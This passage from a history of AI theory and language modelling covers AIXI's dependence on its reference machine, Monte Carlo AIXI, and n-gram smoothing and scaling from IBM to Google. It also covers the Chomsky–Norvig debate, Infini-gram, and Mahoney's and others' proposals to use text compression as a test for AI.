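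Leike and Hutter's main example is a "dogmatic" machine. For any computable way of behaving, however foolish, such a machine gives most of the weight to an environment that seems normal as long as the agent behaves that way, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and this environment has 99.9% of the weight, deviating can bring an expected reward of at most about 0.001, so the agent follows the prescribed behaviour whenever it expects more from doing so. While it does, it never sees evidence against the punishment, so its belief in the punishment never weakens. In one of their examples, the agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. If the prescribed behaviour gets a third of the bits right, so does AIXI, which is worse than tossing a coin.

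This machine differs so little from an ordinary one that, by Leike and Hutter's figures, the ordinary machine's programs need only about ten extra bits to run on it. A pure predictor would make about ten more mistakes as a result, but an agent that plans ahead can make bad decisions for its whole lifetime. Another of their machines makes every action look equally good to an agent with a fixed lifetime.

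The universal intelligence score also depends on the choice of universal machine. With some choices, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum, and AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when the score uses another. An earlier argument for AIXI was that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent has this property, so it is no reason to prefer AIXI.

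Nobody has found a convincing definition of a natural machine that would justify excluding such machines. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. Making the agent explore more can help. An agent called BayesExp eventually learns to act well on average whichever machine it uses, but to do so it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine.

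### The cost of computing it

No computer can run AIXI exactly. A program can compute better and better approximations of AIXI's choices, but it cannot determine when they have become correct. Hutter therefore designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long that take at most t steps per action. Each program proposes an action and gives an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl accepts a program only if it finds a proof that the program never overestimates its reward. It then takes the action proposed by the accepted program with the highest estimate.

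AIXItl takes on the order of t × 2^l steps to choose each action. If programs are limited to 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, there are about 10^30 candidates. A computer that could check 10^18 of them per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. Finding the proofs beforehand takes even longer. AIXItl is also not guaranteed to beat a program that acts well but whose actions can't be justified with a proof.

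The theory measures learning by the amount of data the agent needs and ignores computing time. Hutter illustrates this with RSA, a common encryption method. AIXI would need very few examples to learn to decrypt RSA messages, because the rule for doing so is short, but applying the rule means factoring a huge number, which can take an impossibly long time.

Hutter argues that a formal theory can be valuable even if nobody can compute it, and that AIXI has reduced the AI problem to "(mere) computational questions". This is a fair defence of AIXI as a definition but a much weaker case for progress towards a working machine, because the computational questions include nearly everything that engineers find hard.

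Starting with no knowledge is another obstacle. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because agents that start with some knowledge of Earth would do much better there. Hutter similarly argues that a robot that had to learn everything from experience would run out of battery before it learned to recharge, so it would need some built-in skills.

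### Monte Carlo AIXI

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built an agent that replaces both halves of AIXI, prediction and planning, with methods a desktop computer can run. For prediction, they adapted context tree weighting, a data compression method. It predicts each bit from the most recent ones (up to 96 in most of the tests) by mixing the predictions of many small models, giving simpler models more weight. For planning, the agent samples at least several hundred possible futures from its own predictions and explores the promising ones further. The colleagues included Hutter and David Silver, who later became known for DeepMind's game-playing programs.

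The agent learned nine small games and puzzles by trial and error, without knowing the rules. On eight of them it came close to the best possible score:

| Task | Actions needed to learn it | Planning time per action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Beat an opponent with a predictable habit at rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Listen for a tiger, then open the other door | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
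| Play noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Play poker with a three-card deck | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The ninth was a version of the arcade game Pacman with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when that would have been worthwhile.

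Veness and colleagues also tested how much planning mattered by replacing the search with a simpler one that tries each possible next action and then continues at random. Scores hardly changed on most tasks, which the researchers thought was because those tasks depended more on accurate prediction than on long plans. The exception was a harder version of the tiger puzzle, in which the agent had to listen while sitting down, then stand up before opening a door. There the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. The predictor and the amount of experience were the same, so the drop came from the simpler search.

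The agent's predictor could learn only patterns in the recent bits, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. The agent also couldn't work out for itself when to explore, which AIXI can do in theory, so the researchers had it take random actions while it was learning.

In 2012 Hutter wrote that it would be "sensational" if one algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games by trial and error, and he thought that a variant of this agent might do it. Three years later a team at DeepMind, including Veness, Silver and Legg, reported a single algorithm that had learned to play 49 Atari games, many of them at a human level. Unlike the agent Hutter had in mind, it used a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action directly from the screen, without predicting what would appear next or searching through possible futures.

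### Neural networks trained on random programs

In 2024 Hutter published a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, with David Quarel and Elliot Catt. Some researchers now train neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes training networks to predict the output of programs run on universal computers.

If a computer runs programs whose bits are chosen by coin flips, its outputs occur with exactly the probabilities that Solomonoff's definition assigns to them. Solomonoff's predictor therefore has the shortest average code length on these outputs, and a network trained on them moves closer to that predictor as its predictions improve. *Learning Universal Predictors* reports that networks can learn general prediction strategies this way, and calls the program outputs a valuable source of training data. *Approximate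 Solomonoff Induction* (2026) continues this work by studying how robust such networks are.

Training does most of the computation in advance. Solomonoff's method must reconsider every program for each new sequence, while a trained network makes each prediction in a fixed number of steps. However, the guarantee on errors no longer applies. The random programs also have to be stopped after a limited time, since many would run forever, so the network is never trained on regularities that take longer to compute.

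## Statistical language models from IBM to Google, 1975–2012

Solomonoff and Hutter studied ideal predictors that no computer can run, while speech engineers put very crude ones to practical use. In the mid-1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM built a language model into a speech recogniser. Similar models later went into handwriting readers, spelling correctors and translation systems. Their builders wanted fewer mistakes in transcripts and translations, and most claimed nothing about general intelligence. But they learned a great deal about how prediction improves with data, and their success led to a long argument with the linguist Noam Chomsky over whether predicting text explains anything about language.

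### The noisy channel

IBM treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel, an idea taken from Shannon's theory of communication. The speaker has a sentence W in mind, but the recogniser receives only a sound A. It should choose the sentence that is most probable given the sound, and Bayes' rule breaks that probability into parts:

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

The sound is the same for every candidate sentence, so the recogniser can ignore P(A) and pick the W with the highest P(A | W) × P(W). An acoustic model supplies P(A | W), which measures how well the sound fits the sentence, and the language model supplies P(W), the probability that someone would say that sentence.

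Suppose someone asks for a bowl of ice cream, and the sound fits "I scream" twice as well as "ice cream". If the language model gives "a bowl of ice cream" a thousand times the probability of "a bowl of I scream", the product of the acoustic and language model probabilities favours "ice cream" by 500 to 1.

In the early 1990s IBM researchers applied the same formula to translation. To translate from French, they treated the French sentence as a garbled version of an English one and looked for the most probable original. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023), a history of the field, this mattered later because the two models learn from different data. The translation model, which takes the place of the acoustic model, needs sentences paired with their translations, which are scarce, while the language model can learn from any text in the target language.

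### Counting words

Engineers usually computed P(W) from the chain rule by assuming that each word depends only on the two before it, which gives a trigram model. An n-gram model uses the previous n−1 words. The probabilities come from counts in a corpus, a large collection of text. If "party on" occurs 20 times in the corpus and "party on Friday" 4 times, the probability of "Friday" after "party on" is 4/20, and encoding "Friday" in that context takes 2.3 bits.

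A language model that estimates probabilities directly from counts assigns zero probability, and therefore an infinite code length, to any phrase that never occurs in its corpus. Goodman (2001) gives the example of "party on Tuesday" in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, a Microsoft report that tested most of the methods then in use. If the corpus lacked that phrase, a speech recogniser using the model could never output it, however clearly someone said it.

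A bigger corpus doesn't remove the problem of unseen trigrams. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10^15 possible trigrams, so even a trillion words of text would leave at least 99.9% of them with a count of zero. Most of these are nonsense, but many could appear in real text.

The remedy is smoothing, which takes some probability from the phrases that occurred and gives it to those that didn't. A formula by I. J. Good offers one way to decide how much to take. It estimates the chance that the next phrase will be new by dividing the number of phrases that occurred exactly once by the size of the corpus. If 400,000 trigrams occur once in a million words, about 40% of the trigrams in further text of the same kind should be new.

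The model then has to divide the freed probability among the possible next words. Katz's back-off method, from 1987, does this using a shorter context. If "party on Tuesday" never occurred, the model uses the probability of "Tuesday" after "on", scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Goodman found that mixing the long and short contexts every time works better, because a count of one or two is also unreliable.

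Take the 20 occurrences of "party on", and suppose that ten different words follow it. Subtracting 0.75 from each word's count frees 7.5 of the 20, or 37.5% of the probability. The model shares this out according to how often each word follows "on" in general. If "Friday" and "Tuesday" each have a 1% chance after "on", and the name "Stan" has almost none, the results are:

| Next word | Count after "party on" | Unsmoothed probability | Cost in bits | Smoothed probability | Cost in bits |
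| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friday | 4 | 20% | 2.3 | 16.6% | 2.6 |
| Stan | 1 | 5% | 4.3 | 1.25% | 6.3 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.375% | 8.1 |

Kneser-Ney smoothing, developed in the 1990s, improves the probabilities estimated from the shorter context. "Francisco" is a common word in American newspapers, so ordinary back-off gives it a fairly high probability after "on", even if "on Francisco" never occurs. But "Francisco" nearly always follows "San". Kneser-Ney therefore counts how many different words appear before a given word and ignores how often that word occurs. If "Francisco" and "Tuesday" each occur 1,000 times, but "Francisco" follows only 5 different words and "Tuesday" follows 200, "Tuesday" gets 40 times as much of the freed probability. Goodman found this method better than its rivals at every corpus size and in every combination tested.

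### Goodman's pessimism

Goodman also tried longer sequences, up to 20 words. With about 280 million words of business news, going from four-word to five-word sequences saved 0.06 bits per word, going to six words saved another 0.02, and going to seven saved another 0.01. Sequences longer than that gave no further gain because they were too rarely repeated exactly.

Other methods tried to use information that n-grams miss. A cache raises the probability of words that have already occurred in the same document. Word classes let a model apply what it has learned about "party on Wednesday" to "party on Tuesday". In Ronald Rosenfeld's trigger models, a word like "school" raises the probability of "teacher" much later in the text. Goodman reports that triggers cut perplexity by about 25% in Rosenfeld's work, but by perhaps 7% to 15% when the model already had a cache, since much of the gain came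 from words that predicted their own repetition.

When Goodman combined the best methods, perplexity fell by 41% compared with a standard trigram model. On similar text without punctuation it fell by 38%, but the speech recogniser made only 8.9% fewer word errors. Part of the gap arose because the new model was used only to choose among the recogniser's hundred best guesses for each sentence. Goodman also thought that perplexity makes progress look greater than it is. A drop from 100 to 90 is 10%, but it reduces the code length only from 6.64 to 6.49 bits per word, or about 2%.

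These methods also made the models much larger or slower, so commercial recognisers kept using plain trigrams. Goodman argued that there was no hope of practical reductions in word errors, and that using more training text might help as much as the clever methods.

Goodman was more hopeful about a neural network that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described in 2000. It represented each word by 30 learned numbers, so it could treat words with similar numbers alike without anyone sorting them into classes. Its best perplexity was 258. Goodman built the strongest n-gram model he could from the same information and got a slightly better 254.6, a difference he called meaningless. Bengio's group had combined the network with a weak trigram model, and Goodman expected it to do better with a good one. He called the approach "a very promising area of research".

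### More text

For the next decade, though, the largest gains came from more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill pointed out that researchers were still comparing algorithms on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions were available online. They tested several learning methods on choosing between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Nobody has to label examples for this task, because the word the writer chose serves as the answer. Accuracy kept rising as the training text grew to a billion words, so researchers could learn little from comparisons at a million words about which method would be best with more.

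This was a narrow task with two or three possible answers, and the programs were classifiers, so the result didn't prove that n-gram models would keep improving too. Stronger evidence came from translation. Saphra and colleagues describe a 2005 talk by Franz Och of Google, which one of them remembers attending. Och showed a chart of translation quality against the amount of text used to train the language model. Quality rose with every increase, up to well over a trillion words, and the largest system beat the previous best by a margin that had seemed impossible. Researchers in the audience wondered whether their grants and dissertations were still worthwhile.

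Brants, Popat and colleagues described the system behind the chart in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007). They used many machines to train models with up to 300 billion n-grams on up to two trillion tokens. Kneser-Ney smoothing took a lot of computation at that size, so they invented a cruder rule called Stupid Backoff. If a sequence occurs in the corpus, the rule uses its relative frequency. If not, it drops the first word of the context and multiplies the shorter sequence's score by a fixed number. As the corpus grew, translations made with this rule came close in quality to those made with Kneser-Ney.

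The scores from Stupid Backoff don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities and can't be used to calculate perplexity or code length, or to compress a file. They can still be used to rank translations, and Google's engineers were willing to give up the link between prediction and compression for better translations.

More text also brought diminishing returns. Saphra and colleagues report that each equal gain in translation quality required twice as much text, so ten such gains required about a thousand times as much. Researchers later found a similar pattern in neural language models. The measure of translation quality was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. Critics suspected early on that BLEU favoured systems that assemble translations from stored phrases, as Google's did. But Saphra and colleagues say that attempts to improve translation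 using grammar and meaning produced no lasting inventions, and Google's statistical translator still relied on a table of phrases when neural networks replaced it.

In 2009, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira drew on this experience in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* to argue that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less, and that with enough text, memorising phrases works better than looking for general rules. All three worked at Google, which had released counts of word sequences from a trillion-word corpus in 2006. They thought many tasks required a threshold amount of data. For example, a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs did poorly with thousands of pictures to draw on and quite well with millions.

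Some of the advice in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" has held up very well, above all its recommendation to learn from unlabelled data, which is much more plentiful than labelled data. The paper also advised researchers to rely on words themselves and avoid abstract representations such as clusters of words, arguing that these were hard to learn and lost information. That advice was mistaken, since Bengio's network had already shown the value of learned representations on a small corpus, and the neural systems that later took over translation depend on them.

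Halevy and colleagues were arguing about the best way to build useful software, and did not claim that counting would lead to general intelligence. They described interpreting ordinary language as an unsolved scientific problem, and wrote that a trillion words could support a complete model of some tasks "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data".

### Chomsky's objections

Chomsky had rejected statistical models of language long before Google existed. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957) he compared two sentences:

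- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky wrote that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", nor any part of either, had ever occurred in an English speaker's experience. A model based only on which sequences have occurred should therefore treat the two alike, yet speakers recognise the first as grammatical and the second as ungrammatical.

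Fernando Pereira, one of the three Google researchers, tested this in 2001 with a statistical model that also learned word categories from newspaper text. Norvig reports in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that the model made the first sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the second, a difference of nearly 18 bits. Such a model can learn that adjectives often come before nouns and verbs before adverbs, even without examples of these particular words together. To make sure that Chomsky's sentence was not in the training text, Norvig repeated the test with books published from 1800 to 1954. His model was much cruder and had no word categories, but it still made the first sentence about 10,000 times more probable.

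This refutes the claim that statistics can't tell the two sentences apart, but it doesn't make probability a test of grammar. Both sentences are far less probable than "Effective green products sell well", and a long grammatical sentence full of rare words can be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Norvig considers it an advantage of a statistical model that its probabilities also reflect how sensible a sentence is, and this does help a speech recogniser. Someone who wants to know only whether a sentence is grammatical still has to separate its grammar from its sense.

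Chomsky also claimed in 1969 that the "probability of a sentence" is a useless notion, because any new sentence would have a probability of zero and people produce new sentences all the time. Smoothing answers this objection by giving unseen word sequences a nonzero probability, but according to Norvig, the argument was still influential for decades.

Chomsky also argued early on, correctly, that n-gram models cannot capture a dependence between words that may be any distance apart. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment", the form of "fiddles" depends on "she", and a speaker can put any number of "evers" in between. With enough of these, "she" falls outside the words an n-gram model uses to predict "fiddles". Norvig accepts this but says it counts only against models with a fixed window of words, since other probabilistic models, such as grammars with a probability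 attached to each rule, can handle the dependence.

Engineers could ignore grammaticality for so long partly because ignoring it adds very few bits per word. Goodman calculates that if knowing whether a sentence is grammatical saved one bit, the saving in a 20-word sentence would be only 0.05 bits per word. A model can therefore have a good average score and still lack grammatical knowledge that every speaker has.

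Chomsky also objected that no child could learn the values of a billion parameters in a childhood of 100 million seconds. Norvig replies that nobody learns parameters one at a time, because a single example can change many of them and smoothing sets huge numbers of them at once. That is a good reply about the number of parameters, but Google's models also needed far more text than any child hears. Someone who heard three words a second, without a pause, for all 100 million seconds would hear 300 million words, and Brants and colleagues used more than 6,000 times that many tokens. N-gram models were therefore poor models of how people learn language, and Norvig agrees that nobody proposes them as a serious model of human performance.

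### Prediction and explanation

The dispute resumed in 2011, at a symposium for the 150th anniversary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked about the success of statistical models, and Chomsky answered that their builders had a notion of success new in the history of science, that of "approximating unanalyzed data". Chomsky thought a science of language should find the principles behind what people say, and that a model that only reproduces what they say explains nothing.

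In his essay replying to these remarks, Norvig argues that accurate description has always been a large part of science, and that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. He looked through current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel prizes, and judged that all of the work was more about accurate modelling than about insight. This is weak evidence, since he did the judging himself and admits he may be biased. He argues more convincingly that understanding speech is a problem about probabilities, whatever the rules of grammar turn out to be, because a listener receives an ambiguous signal and has to work out what the speaker most likely meant.

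An example from Norvig helps show what n-gram models still lacked. If every judge on a court shakes hands with every other, the formula n(n−1)/2 gives the number of handshakes for n judges. A table listing the answers for zero to nine judges makes the same predictions over that range. But if the court gains a tenth judge, the formula gives 45 and the table has no entry. N-gram models are much closer to the table. The largest one that Brants and colleagues built stored roughly one sequence for every seven tokens of training text, so it was hardly a summary of English.

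A compression test that counts the model's own size can measure this difference, because it favours a short rule over a long table. In *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, Burfoot (2011) proposed a scientific method in which researchers compete to compress large databases and judge their theories by the size of the result. Burfoot argued that compressing a large body of text would lead to a field much like computational linguistics, and blamed the slow progress of AI on the lack of a rigorous method for testing ideas. Such a test partly meets Chomsky's demand for principles, although a compact program can still be very hard for a person to understand.

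Chomsky and Norvig disagreed mainly about what counts as an explanation. A system could predict text very well, and be very capable, without helping anyone understand how language works. So even if Chomsky was right about science, prediction could still be a good route to intelligent machines.

### Counting with trillions of words

Researchers working on n-gram models were right to use huge amounts of ordinary text, and to score models on text kept out of their training data. Both became standard practice for neural language models. They were wrong to expect that simple counting would suffice given enough data.

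In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) tested counting under much better conditions than Google could in 2007, by indexing five trillion tokens and removing the limit on n. Their program sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that begins there, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. It then counts them by locating the first and last in the sorted list. To predict the next token, the program takes the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that occurs anywhere in the corpus and looks at what followed it there.

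To test accuracy, they used 360 billion tokens from the Pile and removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. A prediction counted as correct if the model gave the true next token a probability above one half. A 5-gram model was right 29% of the time, and the unlimited version 47%. The 5-gram model often failed because four tokens are too few to determine the next one. Missing data can't explain most of its errors, since the four preceding tokens occurred in the corpus for more than 90% of the test tokens.

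Longer matches were much more reliable. When at least 15 preceding tokens matched, the unlimited model was right more than three-quarters of the time. But even with a corpus this large, half of all predictions relied on six matching tokens or fewer. The model was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names such as "Trinity College", but poor at recalling facts. Exact matches don't help when the corpus states the same fact in different words.

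In tests by Shlegeris and colleagues, people guessed only 29% of tokens correctly. The texts, tokens and scoring differed, but even a program that just looks up phrases probably predicts text better than people do. This is another reason not to use prediction skill to compare machines with people.

Counting can still improve a neural model's predictions. Liu and colleagues mixed their counts, now from 1.8 trillion tokens, with the predictions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter neural model, Llama 2. This lowered perplexity on the Pile from 4.65 to 3.95, a reduction of about 0.24 bits per token. In early trials, however, the mixture was no better than Llama 2 alone at writing open-ended text and sometimes worse, because the counts occasionally introduced a completely irrelevant word and the text then went off topic.

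## Mahoney's argument that compressing text is a test for AI

IBM's and Google's engineers valued language models as parts of speech recognisers and translators. Matt Mahoney, then a doctoral student at the Florida Institute of Technology, made a much bigger claim for them in a one-page conference paper from 1999, *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that compressing text as well as possible is harder than passing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A program that could compress text that well could therefore also converse like a person. This is the most explicit early version of the claim that predicting text is enough for human-like conversation.

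### Answering from probabilities

A language model can give a probability to the transcript of a conversation just as it can to a page of a novel. In the later rationale for his compression benchmark, Mahoney explains how a machine could use these probabilities to answer questions:

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

Here q is the conversation so far, ending in the judge's latest question, and a is a possible answer. Suppose one conversation in a million begins with "What colour is the sky?", and 0.9 in a million begin with that question followed by the answer "Blue". The machine should then answer "Blue" with probability 0.9. It doesn't need a list of all possible answers, because it can use the chain rule to choose its reply one symbol at a time.

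If the machine's probabilities exactly match those of human conversation, its answers have the same distribution as a person's, and no judge can do better than guess. The machine would also be as consistent as people are, because q includes everything said earlier. If it had mentioned two sisters, it would very rarely call itself an only child later.

### Human, machine and judge

The 1999 paper uses three probability distributions: L for the human's answers, M for the machine's, and J for the answers the judge expects from a human. In Mahoney's model, the judge picks the contestant whose answers are less surprising on average. If the answers come from a distribution P, the judge's average surprise in bits is the cross-entropy

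H_J(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ J(x)

and the machine wins when H_J(M) < H_J(L).

Suppose people answer "Blue" 90% of the time and "Grey" 10% of the time, and the judge knows this. "Blue" then carries 0.15 bits of surprise and "Grey" 3.32, so a human contestant averages 0.47. A machine that always says "Blue" averages 0.15 and wins, although people don't answer that way. The same machine would fail as a compressor, because it gives "Grey" a probability of zero and so has no code for it. The shortest average code requires the machine's distribution, M, to equal the human one, L, while many other distributions can win the game, especially if the judge is wrong about how people answer. Mahoney therefore called optimal compression the harder problem.

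This judge is easy to fool, but a more careful one could notice that a contestant always gives the most common answer and conclude that it is a machine. To fool the more careful judge, the machine has to match the real distribution of human answers more closely, which makes the two problems closer in difficulty.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that human conversation has a single probability distribution, shared by the human contestant and the judge, and that the judge uses it to evaluate answers. Mahoney replies that dropping either assumption only helps the machine. If people differ, the judge will attribute some odd answers to normal variation. If the judge can't recognise an unlikely answer, it won't give the machine away. This reply is right for a perfect model, which no judge can distinguish from a human by any method. But if the model is imperfect, a judge who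 has learned how machines usually write can look for those patterns.

The argument depends more on the model being perfect than its simple formula suggests. A model could match people exactly except that it reserves 1% of its probability at each word for nonsense. Compressing human text with it would take less than 0.015 extra bits per word, a difference few benchmarks would detect. But when the model writes, one word in a hundred would be nonsense, and only about 5% of its 300-word conversations would contain none. Code length depends on how well the model predicts human text, while a judge sees the text the model produces. A programmer could stop the model from choosing very improbable words, which would improve its conversation but make it compress text less well.

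The formula also needs the probabilities of conversations, but Mahoney's benchmark consists of encyclopedia articles. An excellent compressor of Wikipedia might predict conversation poorly. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by imagining a compression test on a very large collection of dialogue. Mahoney considered Wikipedia close enough to human communication in general, as long as a compressor had to learn grammar, meaning and coherence to do well on it.

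Mahoney believed that people must implicitly know the probabilities of sentences, because their speech and writing follow those probabilities. The experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues count against this, since people predicted text worse than a small model that wrote much less coherently than people do. A machine can therefore match people at predicting text long before it can converse like a person.

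### Why compression instead of conversation

Mahoney preferred compression as a test because it is quick, quantitative, objective and repeatable. A Turing test is expensive, and its result depends on who takes part, so researchers have to average over many people. Legg and Hutter mention a judge who mistook a real person for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". A compression score can also register a small improvement, whereas a pass-or-fail test, according to Legg and Hutter, gives researchers little guidance while every machine is far from passing.

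In 1999 Mahoney ran seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, with both texts reduced to 27 symbols. The best program needed 1.86 bits per character for the first book and 1.94 for the second, against an upper bound of 1.3 from the human experiments. He then scrambled Hardy's novel by swapping letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. The swaps left the uncompressed file the same size but made it harder to compress, especially for the better compressors. This suggests that those programs were using the order of words and phrases as well as spelling. The result supports using compression to rank language models, but only modestly, because all seven programs were still far from the human figure.

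Mahoney didn't claim to know whether the benchmark would lead to AI. But he expected that if a program could compress Wikipedia as well as a person can predict its text, it would solve the problem of building a language model. He considered it a separate problem to give a system the knowledge it needed for a particular job. He also left open whether a machine could learn language from unlabelled text alone, which researchers disagreed about for years.

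### Dowe and Hajek's extra condition

Two years before Mahoney's paper, Dowe and Hajek's *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (1997) proposed adding compression to the Turing Test. The machine would still have to hold a conversation, but it would also have to contain what Sanghi and Dowe's *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003) describes as "a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain".

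The condition rules out a famous counterexample, a machine that passes by looking up every reply in an enormous table. If a short conversation runs to 1,000 characters and English carries about one bit per character, there are about 10^300 plausible conversations. Nobody could build the table, but philosophers have used it to argue that good answers don't prove intelligence. A machine with a compressed representation has to work out its replies from something much smaller than the table.

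Dowe and Hajek set the condition because they associated compression with inductive learning, the discovery of general rules from particular cases. Sanghi and Dowe point out that people admire Newton, Darwin and Einstein mainly for this ability. The link between induction and compression comes from the minimum message length principle, which is closely related to minimum description length.

Sanghi and Dowe's own program shows how misleading test answers can be. It had about 960 lines of code and could answer only a few kinds of question, such as finding the next number in a sequence. For multiple-choice questions it couldn't process, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score expected from guessing. It averaged about 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100, although people had to rewrite most of the questions first. Its scores on individual tests ranged from 59 to 112.5, and it did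 worst on those that needed general knowledge and language.

Dowe and Hajek made compression an extra requirement, while Mahoney wanted it to replace the conversation. Dowe remained cautious about the stronger idea. In *Compression and intelligence* (2011), Dowe, Hernández Orallo and Das warn against a naive view of "intelligence as compression" and ask where intelligence needs compression and whether that compression should be lossless or lossy.

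### The C-Prize

Mahoney's paper helped inspire *The C-Prize* (Bowery, 2005), a post to an internet discussion group on compression. It proposed a public contest that would pay for each new record in compressing a large body of text. An entry would be a program that takes no input and prints the whole text, so its size would include any knowledge it used. If the record compression ratio rose from R₀ to R₀ + X, the winner would get X/(R₀ + X) of the prize fund. Raising the ratio from 5 to 5.5, for example, would earn about 9% of the fund.

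Bowery argued that engineers couldn't tell whether they were making progress in AI without an agreed figure of merit, which the field lacked, and that the compression ratio could serve as one. He also thought that anyone able to predict what people will say must have modelled their minds, and so must have all their mental abilities and more. That is plausible for perfect prediction, since a machine would have to be able to find a mathematician's new proof to predict every line of it. But the few lines that require insight add little to the average code length, so a machine can score well without predicting them.

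In the discussion that followed, Mahoney said he had proposed almost the same contest, with a $50,000 prize, the year before to the US National Science Foundation, which had declined to fund it. When Mahoney mentioned Hutter's work on AIXI, Bowery said the AI community's failure to find such a proof decades earlier was one of humanity's greatest losses of potential. Mahoney thought that researchers had ignored the theory because it gave no practical method, and that people could still dispute whether Hutter's formal agent was a good model of human behaviour.

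Bowery first wanted to use a terabyte of text, then suggested Wikipedia when Mahoney objected that few people could process that much. He worried that its volunteer writers were not representative, and that contestants might add articles that looked complicated but had a short description only they knew. A snapshot taken before anyone had thought of this trick would be safe. Hutter later funded a contest of this kind, which became the Hutter Prize.

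### Objections and replies

Mahoney argues that understanding text and compressing it are linked, even though people understand text and can't compress files. He says the part people can't do, turning exact probabilities into codes, is easy for computers. The hard part is knowing that "roses are red" is much more probable than "roses are rod" or "roses red are", and people are good at this. But their ability to rank such sentences is no evidence that they can estimate probabilities accurately.

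Lossless compression also has to preserve details that don't matter. People usually remember the gist of a passage and forget its wording, so a program that could restore the meaning in different words might be a better demonstration of intelligence. Mahoney agreed that this would be impressive, but testing it would require human judges to decide whether the program had kept the meaning. He also thought that preserving the exact wording added little to the compressed size. If there are a thousand ways to write a sentence, specifying one of them takes about ten bits, which is a tenth of the total for a 100-character sentence compressed to one bit per character.

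Irrelevant detail takes up far more space in sound than in text. Mahoney estimated that good-quality speech needs about 8,000 bits per second, while a compressed transcript of the same words needs about 20. This is a good reason to test language models on text, because a contest on raw sound or images would mostly reward the coding of noise.

Legg and Hutter report a doubt about turning a strong compressor into a general AI. Mahoney's formula partly answers it by directly converting a predictor into a program that can hold a conversation. But the program gives the answer a person would probably give, which may be wrong. If most people misremember a date, an ideal imitator will usually give the wrong date too. Someone who wants correct answers, or help in reaching a goal, needs to add something that selects for them.

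Burfoot, who wanted researchers to test scientific theories by compression, disagreed with Mahoney about how to pursue compression research. Since every theory must make assumptions about its subject, he thought researchers should first build specialised theories, such as one of English or of the appearance of oak trees, and then look for general ones that cover all languages or all trees. Chomsky's idea that all human languages share a universal grammar could then be tested by checking whether one general theory, adapted to each language, compresses text in that language about as well as a theory made only for it.

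Burfoot therefore thought that Mahoney and Hutter were wrong to hope for a single all-purpose compressor. He complained that most contestants had worked on general methods that would do equally well on music or program code. He also blamed the choice of data, since a specialised compressor would need thousands of lines of code to handle Wikipedia's markup. He thought that with clean text, contestants would have seen that they were building language models and borrowed better methods from that field. Mahoney had argued earlier that most real sources of text have similar flaws, and that the clutter follows simpler rules than the language does.

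The language models that eventually learned to converse were general-purpose learners with hardly any linguistic theory built in by hand, so Burfoot's preference for specialised theories looks mistaken. His complaint about the data was fairer, because much of enwik9 is markup.

### One gigabyte

Mahoney thought a gigabyte of text was about the right amount for the test. Alan Turing had predicted in 1950 that a machine with 10^9 bits of memory would pass his test within fifty years, and a gigabyte of English compressed to one bit per character takes up the same amount. Mahoney also cited an estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that human long-term memory holds about 10^9 bits.

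His other estimates started from what people hear and read. Someone exposed to 150 words a minute for 12 hours a day would take in about 4 gigabytes of text in 20 years, or about 1 gigabyte compressed. Learning vocabulary alone might take much less text. If a person knows 60,000 words and has to encounter each about 20 times to learn it, 12 million words of text would be enough, because the rarest of those 60,000 occurs about once in 600,000 words.

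In *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, a summary of his planned dissertation, Mahoney estimated how much training text a language model would need to reach Shannon's human range. He plotted the performance of more than 30 published models against their size and extended the trend to that range, which gave an estimate of 10^8 to 10^10 characters. He concluded that the AI problem was close to being solved, but acknowledged that it was hard to see a trend in models built by so many different researchers.

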